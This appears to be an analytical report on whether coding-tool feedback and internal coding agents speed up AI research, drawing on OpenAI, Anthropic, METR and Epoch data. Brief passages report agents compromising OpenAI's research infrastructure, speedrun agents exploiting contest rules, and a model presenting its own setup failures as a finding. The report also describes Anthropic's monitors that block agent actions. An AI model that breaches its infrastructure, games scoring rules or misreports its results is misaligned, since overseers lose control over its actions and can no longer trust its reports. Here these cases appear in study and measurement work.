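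The company can give the rarer sessions more weight. In the example, counting each business session 20 times and each individual one twice restores the 60–40 balance. But the estimates become much noisier, because the 23 weighted sessions are only about as informative as 8 equally weighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the 3 available business sessions resemble the 57 missing ones. They probably don't, since a company with sensitive code has more reason to leave Privacy Mode on. Weighting can't represent organisations that never allow training, because none of their sessions are available.

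Real-time RL probably has the same bias, because it updates Composer on the contents of live sessions and so also has to leave out code from users with Privacy Mode on. Using fresh data avoids training on sessions from an outdated policy, but it still excludes these users.

Restrictions on outputs may remove a different part of the data, the hardest tasks. If programmers give routine jobs to Cursor's cheaper models and save the hardest problems for the best outside model, excluding the outside model's sessions leaves tasks that are easier than the programmers' actual work. The developer can replace some of the hard tasks with constructed ones, as Cursor did for Grok 4.5, but users then have less influence on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

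The gap is probably even wider for AI research. The most relevant sessions would come from engineers at leading AI laboratories, which have a strong reason to keep their code away from a tool that a competitor owns. But a laboratory can collect this kind of data without Cursor's customers, by recording its own researchers as they work with its own agents.

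## How AI laboratories use coding agents in their own research

By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, and Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Both companies have published data on how their staff use coding agents. It is clear from the data that the agents do a lot of work, but much harder to tell how much they speed up research.

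### One experiment from idea to result

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts a laboratory's research into six phases. To illustrate what happens in each, suppose a researcher suspects that a model's pretraining data contains too many near-copies of the same code files, and that removing them would make the model better at programming.

- *Decide.* The team has forty ideas and enough computing power to test ten. Somebody has to judge that this one deserves a place.
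- *Design.* The researcher plans to train six small models, three on the original data and three on the filtered data, and to compare their scores on a coding benchmark. Training three of each shows how much the scores vary by chance.
- *Build.* An agent writes a program that finds near-copies, produces the filtered dataset and connects both datasets to the training code.
- *Run.* The agent starts the six training runs and watches them. During the night a machine fails, and the agent restarts that run from its last checkpoint.
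- *Analyse.* The filtered models score 31.0 on average and the others 30.0. Identical runs differ by about half a point, so the gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error, which is promising but not conclusive with so few runs. Somebody also has to check what else the filter removed. If it threw out most of the machine-generated code, that could explain the gain.
- *Communicate.* The agent drafts a summary with charts, and the team uses it to decide whether to repeat the test on a larger model.

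AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI for an earlier study described much the same loop. They came up with hypotheses quickly and took a long time to implement them, but said both steps were crucial. An agent that only builds and runs experiments can therefore save a researcher many hours without contributing ideas, but it can't make a poorly chosen experiment worthwhile.

Epoch AI also rates how far AI automates each of the sixty-odd tasks on its list, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Epoch acknowledges that the list, which is based on how people do research today, would not capture progress that AI made in a quite different way.

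### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published two reports on its researchers' use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", appeared on 6 September. A follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", came out on 18 November. Use of agents grew quickly between the two:

| | September report | November report |
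|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's use per day, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agents' running time per researcher per day, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |

A fourfold rise between mid-August and October fits the trend that *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) found in the company's data. The heaviest users use far more than the median user. In August, each person in the top tenth of the research organisation used more than $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the top figure in the November report as $23,000.

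Outside customers pay list prices, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Even so, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and OpenAI would be unlikely to spend that much on coding agents that didn't help.

In the November report, 5.7 workdays of agent running time come to about 46 hours a day for each researcher, equivalent to two agents running around the clock. That isn't the same as having 5.7 extra colleagues, because an agent that tries ten bad fixes runs for longer than one that finds the right fix at once. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and the people who build infrastructure.

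Agents have also spread through departments that do no research. OpenAI reports that from November 2025 to June 2026, median use among active users rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Some of the growth in research must therefore reflect a company-wide move from chatbots to agents.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by Epoch's phases. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning was still a minimal share. Token counts understate planning, because an agent can choose between two experiments in a sentence, while the code for either takes thousands of tokens. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide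 whether to scale up a system, which is better evidence about planning than the token counts.

Technical help from coding agents has replaced some help from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell.

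### Success on the tasks that researchers delegate

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the November report's figures for tasks completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September report counted successes differently: a task could count as a success even if a person helped. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

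Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The 79% may be less impressive than it sounds, because if nine training runs in ten are healthy, an agent that always reports a healthy run is right 90% of the time. The share of faults that the agents caught would be a better measure.

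For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examined researchers' sessions, to judge whether tasks succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a ground truth, meaning real evidence of the outcome, and grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out uncertain cases and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

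A success rate that leaves out uncertain cases can be far from the true rate. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeed, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Some kinds of work also have clear outcomes more often than others. It is easy to tell whether a crashed job is running again, but two researchers may disagree about whether an analysis is good.

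The rise from 23% to 46% is also an imperfect measure of progress, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of novel ones, and never improves. If routine tasks make up 26% of what researchers give it, it completes 23% overall. If researchers learn what it does well and increase the share of routine tasks to 72%, it completes 46%. The Rundown AI similarly argues that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain OpenAI's trend.

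The published rates could instead understate the improvement if the tasks within each time band became harder. OpenAI has the impression that researchers now delegate longer and more high-level tasks. It could settle the question by saving a few hundred of March's tasks, with the code as it stood at the time, and giving them to both the March and October models.

Growth in computing power also makes it harder to isolate the effect of coding agents. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, spread, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. More computing power allows a laboratory to run more experiments even if nobody works any faster.

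In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, which was then OpenAI's newest model. Within a week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models had fallen by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models had risen enough to make up about 85% of the loss. This suggests that researchers use whatever computing power they can get. If computing power is the limit, agents could write experiments much faster without researchers running many more of them.

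OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That is a strong endorsement, although the trade was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

### Anthropic's merged code and staff surveys

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared codebase, usually after a review. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026.

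Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported a much smaller rise of 67% in merged pull requests per engineer per day. A pull request is a set of changes that an engineer submits together, so it is closer to a finished piece of work than a line of code is. However, the two figures cover different periods, and much of the growth in code came after January.

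Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output grows when they produce eight times as much code. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than double output. Kwa's colleagues don't all agree. Anthropic's own estimate is lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

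These two estimates can both be right. Claude's code may be wordier than an engineer's, or include a lot of low-priority work, in which case Kwa's starting assumption fails. Each researcher might also produce twice as much while the research as a whole speeds up less, because everyone is waiting for the same computing power.

The staff surveys have similar problems. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) summarizes a study in which 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated a productivity gain of 50%, up from 20%. They also reported that 27% of the work would not have been done without Claude. In the original study, Anthropic classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for minor annoyances, such as tidying code to make it easier to maintain. Such work has some value, but counting it at full value exaggerates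 the gain, since staff had previously decided it wasn't worth their time.

By March 2026, the estimates were much higher. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing.

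Anthropic also measures the success rate of its staff's Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this work would normally take two to three days.

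A Claude model judges these sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A judge from the same model family as the agent may miss the same mistakes. An engineer supervising six agents may also miss a mistake they would have caught while supervising one, and the uncorrected session then looks like a success.

### How much of its research Claude leads

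In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and arranged them in a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch's scale from 0 to 5.

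In August, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4), compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The index weights tasks by the human working time they involve.

This measure is more informative than a line count because it covers planning and analysis as well as code. But the jump from under 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude's share of a typical task rose steadily from 55% to 65%, and the rater drew the line for "most of the task" at 60%, that task would jump from level 3 to level 4. A person still supervises all of the work that Claude leads, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that staff time fell by 26%.

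The one substantial outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence. According to The Rundown AI, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

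### Research work that agents have done

Using coding agents internally can improve a laboratory's next model in three ways. The agents can do research, staff can find and fix the agents' faults, and the laboratory can train on the recorded sessions. Laboratories have disclosed the most about the agents' research.

At OpenAI, coding agents seem to have gone from carrying out ideas to helping produce them. In interviews with the company, researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

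Anthropic has let Claude agents run a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

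Google DeepMind's best-known example is AlphaEvolve, an agent announced in May 2025 that writes many variants of a program, tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. It made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. This is direct evidence of a model helping to train its successors, but it also shows that the overall effect can be small when an agent improves only one part of a process.

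Cursor used agents to build many of Grok 4.5's training environments. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, then large groups of agents built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and describes the work as one way the previous model sped up progress on the next.

If an engineer specifies a weak check, though, the agents will build environments that reward the wrong thing, and they can build a great many of them. The people involved write much less code than before, but each of their decisions has more effect on the training.

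Grok 4.5 is the clearest public case of coding agents producing training material for a model that then writes code for customers. It provides little evidence of the value of users' reactions, because Cursor's previous model, Composer 2.5, had learned mainly from code and simulated tasks. Agents with that training could have built environments without customers' ratings of edits.

### Faults that staff notice and fix

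Staff who use a model all day find its flaws, often before customers have access to it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release, and the company tracked the model's success rate during that period separately.

OpenAI has disclosed that in July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that provided isolated computing environments for training, then restored it with strict limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Because of the incident, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, a safety change that at first slowed model development.

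At Anthropic, automatic monitors find most of the problems. One system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another reviews completed sessions and flags about 100,000 a week, of which people examine around 50. A blocked action improves the model only if somebody turns it into a test or a training example, and no published figure shows how often that happens.

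### Researchers' sessions as training data

Nothing public shows that OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models on its researchers' sessions. OpenAI's September report and *When AI builds itself* both use such sessions, but only to measure how well the agents did. The closest thing to a disclosure is in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which lists data generated internally at Anthropic among the model's training sources. That data could include staff sessions, but it could equally be text that models wrote for training.

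Anthropic has tested Claude models on sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Proposals from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 were judged better in 51% of comparisons, and those from Mythos Preview in 64%.

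The test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. But the method would need little change to produce training data. Each moment is a realistic research problem, the researcher's detour is an example of a poor answer, and the rest of the session contains evidence about what would have worked. Customers of a code editor are unlikely to supply many problems like these.

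A laboratory would have plenty of sessions to choose from. If each session at Anthropic took 110 steps, as Grok 4.7 does on CursorBench, a billion decisions a month would amount to about nine million sessions. But few would contain much human reaction, because researchers who run several agents at once comment on a small part of what each one does, and will comment on even less as the agents need less help. So the laboratory would have to get most of its rewards from the outcomes of the experiments.

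The laboratory owns both the sessions and the model that produced them, so ownership wouldn't be an obstacle as it is for Cursor. Secrecy might be one, because a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished research could reveal some of it to a competitor who asked the right questions. The laboratory could avoid this by training a separate version only for its own staff.

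## Whether skill at coding carries over to AI research

An agent that programs well could speed up AI research by writing the research code faster. Its training in programming might also have made it better at other parts of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The speedup from faster coding alone has a limit, which is easy to calculate. It is much harder to find out whether training in programming makes a model a better researcher.

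### The limit set by everything except coding

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on software engineering and 60 on everything else. If agents make the engineering five times faster, it takes 8 days instead of 40, and the whole project takes 68 days. The research then goes only about 1.47 times as fast.

In general, if s is the share of the work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets, then

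overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here 1 − s is the time for the unchanged work and s/k is the time for the accelerated work, both as fractions of the original total. As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the overall speed approaches 1/(1 − s) times the original. If s is 40%, the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 times the original speed, even if the coding takes no time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run when only part of it is sped up.

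| Share of the work that gets faster | 5 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.27 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 9.17 | 10 |

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies this law to AI progress and argues that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts AI can do would raise the overall pace only slightly. The table supports this if AI can speed up 40% of the work, but if it could speed up 90% a hundredfold, research would go nine times as fast.

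A lot depends on s, which is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's list of research tasks would be a natural starting point, but it doesn't give the working time for each task. Anthropic's index weights tasks by working time, but it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done.

The speedup k is uncertain too, and it can be less than 1. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early that year. The same slowdown would lengthen the 100-day project in the example above to almost 108 days.

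A follow-up that August suggested one reason. METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's codebases to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 attempts that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Even those that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of human work, on tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

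These results are now out of date. In July 2026, METR cited developers' own estimates that AI roughly doubled their productivity and Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, but advised caution about both. It also noted that an accurate trial is now very difficult to run. One likely problem is that developers who rely on agents may hold back the tasks they would least like to do by hand, which would leave the trial with the tasks where AI helps least.

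### How the shares change as agents take over the coding

Once agents have made the coding five times faster, it takes 8 of the project's 68 days, or 12%. Making it five times faster again would save only 6.4 days and speed up the project by another 10%, whereas the first fivefold gain sped it up by 47%. If the project also includes 20 days of analysis, halving that time would now save more than making the coding instant.

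This means that improvements in coding alone, including any from users' reactions, help a laboratory less the more it has already automated its coding. It also means the date of a measurement matters, because someone who timed researchers today might find they spent 12% of their time on code and conclude that coding agents could never have made much difference.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but they may not. A team with forty ideas would normally discuss which ten to test. If the code for a small experiment takes an afternoon instead of two weeks, the team could try all forty and spend less time choosing. Faster coding would then replace some of the judgement, and the true gain would be larger than the formula predicts. But forty experiments produce four times as many results to interpret as ten, so analysis might take more of the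 team's time.

Some tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo that summarises an experiment's main findings, which agents might not need if they could share results another way.

### Computing power for experiments

Testing all forty ideas also takes computing power. Suppose a laboratory's staff can write the code for 80 experiments a week, and its chips can run 100. Faster coding can then raise the laboratory's output by at most 25%, to 100 experiments a week. In this example, researchers write one experiment while others run, so the slower of the two steps limits the total.

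In METR's July 2026 study, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and in most runs the experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the total cost. If the figure is 80%, even free use of the AI model would reduce the cost of the research by only a fifth.

METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because each agent had continuous access to 32 GPUs. Two of the most successful human contributors to the same project each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their improvements. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But the project's model trains in under two minutes, and METR notes that testing a change to a frontier model's pretraining may take millions of dollars of computing power.

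Agents can ease this limit by making experiments more efficient. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts fast progress here because efficiency gains are easy to measure.

### Agents and people on the same optimisation problem

METR's agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR calculated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

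METR then gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each and compared their progress with what people would have achieved for the same money. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two are equal. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, because their recorded gains were timing noise. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. These gains are equivalent to one or two human contributions. The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

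The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and particularly liked one of GPT-5.5's improvements. The agent measured how long each training step took, found that the program was loading data inefficiently, and rewrote the data-loading code. A programmer at an online shop might do much the same to fix a slow web page, so this is a good example of ordinary programming skill contributing to AI research.

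But the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. Some changes only exploited the rules, such as stopping training when the score first reached the target. The agents could keep writing and testing code until the money ran out, but they found few new ideas. METR tested them without human help, so a researcher working with an agent might have achieved much more.

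### Two unpublished papers

The speedrun is timed, so an agent can always check whether a change helped. Many research questions have no such measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions. They were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect shifts in the data given to models that make predictions from tables.

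For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for their own papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

The papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. However, the agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and solving almost every technical problem themselves. For example, when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

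The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents had trouble interpreting their results. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It tried one, got some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tested six approaches to detecting shifted data and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly on weak evidence. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called drawing this conclusion from a few failures "highly non-scientific".

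If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ideas. Agents get little practice at avoiding this mistake from programming, because a failed software test usually does mean the code is wrong. Training on thousands of tasks with automatic tests might encourage an agent to give up on ideas too quickly, although Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this.

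The agents also made poor use of the criticism they received. They could have other AI models review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

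This division between engineering and judgement is close to what researchers had predicted. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews in which AI researchers considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. But most also predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research.

### How much weight two papers can bear

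Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results.

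Bias probably doesn't explain scores this low, especially since both papers also broke the conference's page limit. A more serious gap is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had months and far more GPU time. The study therefore shows that the agents' work fell short of a conference paper, but not how the agents compare with a person under the same limits.

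Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated the data-shift question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and again ran experiments that were too small. But it found a real dataset with a natural shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

An earlier benchmark, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), found similar problems on research questions that do have a score. It uses the code from five prize-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 conferences, with each paper's new method removed. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the older ones that remained. An agent running GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded in only 1 of 15 attempts, though that time it also beat the original paper's method. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2,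 from November and December 2025, were also capable of good results but unreliable.

The GPT-5 agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of ResearchGym's 39 sub-tasks, so it often failed at the engineering as well. By the summer of 2026, Opus 4.8 could complete all the engineering for a research paper but still couldn't produce a good one. This could mean engineering skill improved faster than research judgement, but the comparison is rough because each ResearchGym attempt cost only about $10 to $20 and ended within a day.

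### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Epoch AI has tested several newer models on its own work, which is a different kind of research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

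*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In one pilot experiment, the code worked, but GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

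Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's score rose 17 points from version 5.1 to 5.2 in about a month, so the weaknesses Kirgis and colleagues found may not last.

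Even 82% doesn't mean that the model saves 82% of the work, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch has, however, begun to hand over basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's work also differs from a laboratory's, since it mostly studies AI and doesn't build it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) addresses the narrower question of AI research and development and answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

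### Evidence that training on code improves other skills

All of these tests show that agents are better at the engineering than at the rest of research. They don't show whether training on code helps with the rest, because an agent might be a poor researcher and still be a much better one than it would have been without that training.

One way to test whether coding skill carries over is to check whether the models that code best also do best at other tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The two models then tied on Epoch's own work in October, so Fable's lead in software gave it no visible advantage there.

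The next versions are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on a benchmark covering eleven fields, including chip design, law and AI self-improvement, but was bad at software engineering. A model can evidently lead overall without being the best programmer. But GPT-6.2 Astra also did much worse than Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work, as one would expect if coding skill carried over. Models from different companies differ in size, data and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of coding.

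In a controlled experiment reported in *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with reinforcement learning on real software fixes from GitHub. The model proposed a fix, and the reward depended on how closely it matched the human developers' fix. Although it trained only on software, the model also improved at mathematics and general language understanding. A version of the same model that instead learned by imitating examples got worse on average at tasks outside its training.

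This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning on ordinary programming can improve other skills. The improvement also came from records of developers' work, similar to those a coding tool collects. But Llama 3.3 is a 2024 model that had not had extensive training in reasoning, so it had more to gain than a current model. Answering mathematics questions with known answers is also very different from deciding whether a failed experiment should end a line of research.

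### Research judgement in users' corrections

A model might learn some of that judgement from the users of coding tools. If a coding agent concludes that the database is making a page slow, the programmer may reply, "you only checked one customer". A researcher might make the same objection to an experiment on a small dataset. Like research, debugging involves forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and abandoning theories that don't fit. If many such corrections taught a model to look for more evidence, it might do so in research too.

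The corrections would have to reach the model, though. Users mostly accept a change or complain about it based on what they notice soon afterwards, but a research team can take weeks to learn that it dropped a good idea too early. It may never learn what the idea would have achieved, whereas a programmer usually finds out whether a page got faster. Even laboratories' own sessions therefore contain few corrections about ideas dropped too early.

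AI reviewers might provide similar feedback without any users. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if a model is better at judging research than producing it, its verdicts could serve as rewards. But their study can't show that the reviewers judge accurately, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. To test this, researchers would also need to give the reviewers good papers.

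A developer could measure what users contribute by training one model with users' conversations and another without them, as suggested earlier for Grok 4.5, and then giving both models the questions from a larger set of unpublished papers.

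## Whether use of coding tools speeds up AI research: the argument premise by premise

The case that ordinary use of coding tools speeds up AI research rests on four claims: that users' reactions make a model better at coding, that the improvement reaches the models that do AI research, that better coding speeds up that research, and that the faster research produces better models soon enough to repeat the cycle. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but far weaker evidence that ordinary users contribute much to the speedup.

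### Better coding from users' reactions

The best evidence for the first claim comes from Cursor. Tab's users accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer, and slightly more of Composer's edits stayed in the code. Users also know things that no constructed task contains, such as which of two working fixes suits the rest of a company's code.

But most of these gains are in how well the models suit their users. An agent could improve on every measure in Composer's A/B test without getting better at finding bugs in training code.

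Users can also help without judging code well, by reporting problems. If hundreds of them complain that an agent gives up whenever a command takes more than ten minutes, the developers can build training tasks with slow commands and use automatic tests to supply the reward. The users only have to be right that something is going wrong. Cursor already turns complaints into training tasks in this way, so its users probably improve its models' coding at least somewhat.

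### From users to the models that do research

Whether the improvement goes any further depends on who trains the model and what else that company does. For Cursor's Tab, the argument fails here for practical purposes. Cursor was an editor company that did no frontier research when it released its new version of Tab in September 2025. Users' reactions changed the weights of a completion model, which nobody asks to plan or run an experiment. AI researchers who typed code in Cursor would have seen fewer distracting suggestions, like any other programmer, which might have saved them a few minutes a day. Other companies could copy the method, as the RLinf team did, but they would have to learn from their own users because copying the method doesn't give them what Tab learned from Cursor's.

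Cursor's merger with SpaceXAI created a real route from customers' coding sessions to later models. Grok 4.5 trained on stored sessions from Cursor, and Cursor then had Grok 4.5 regenerate the worked examples used to fine-tune Grok 4.6. Something a customer taught an agent in 2025 could therefore have influenced Grok 4.5 and, through the examples it regenerated, Grok 4.6.

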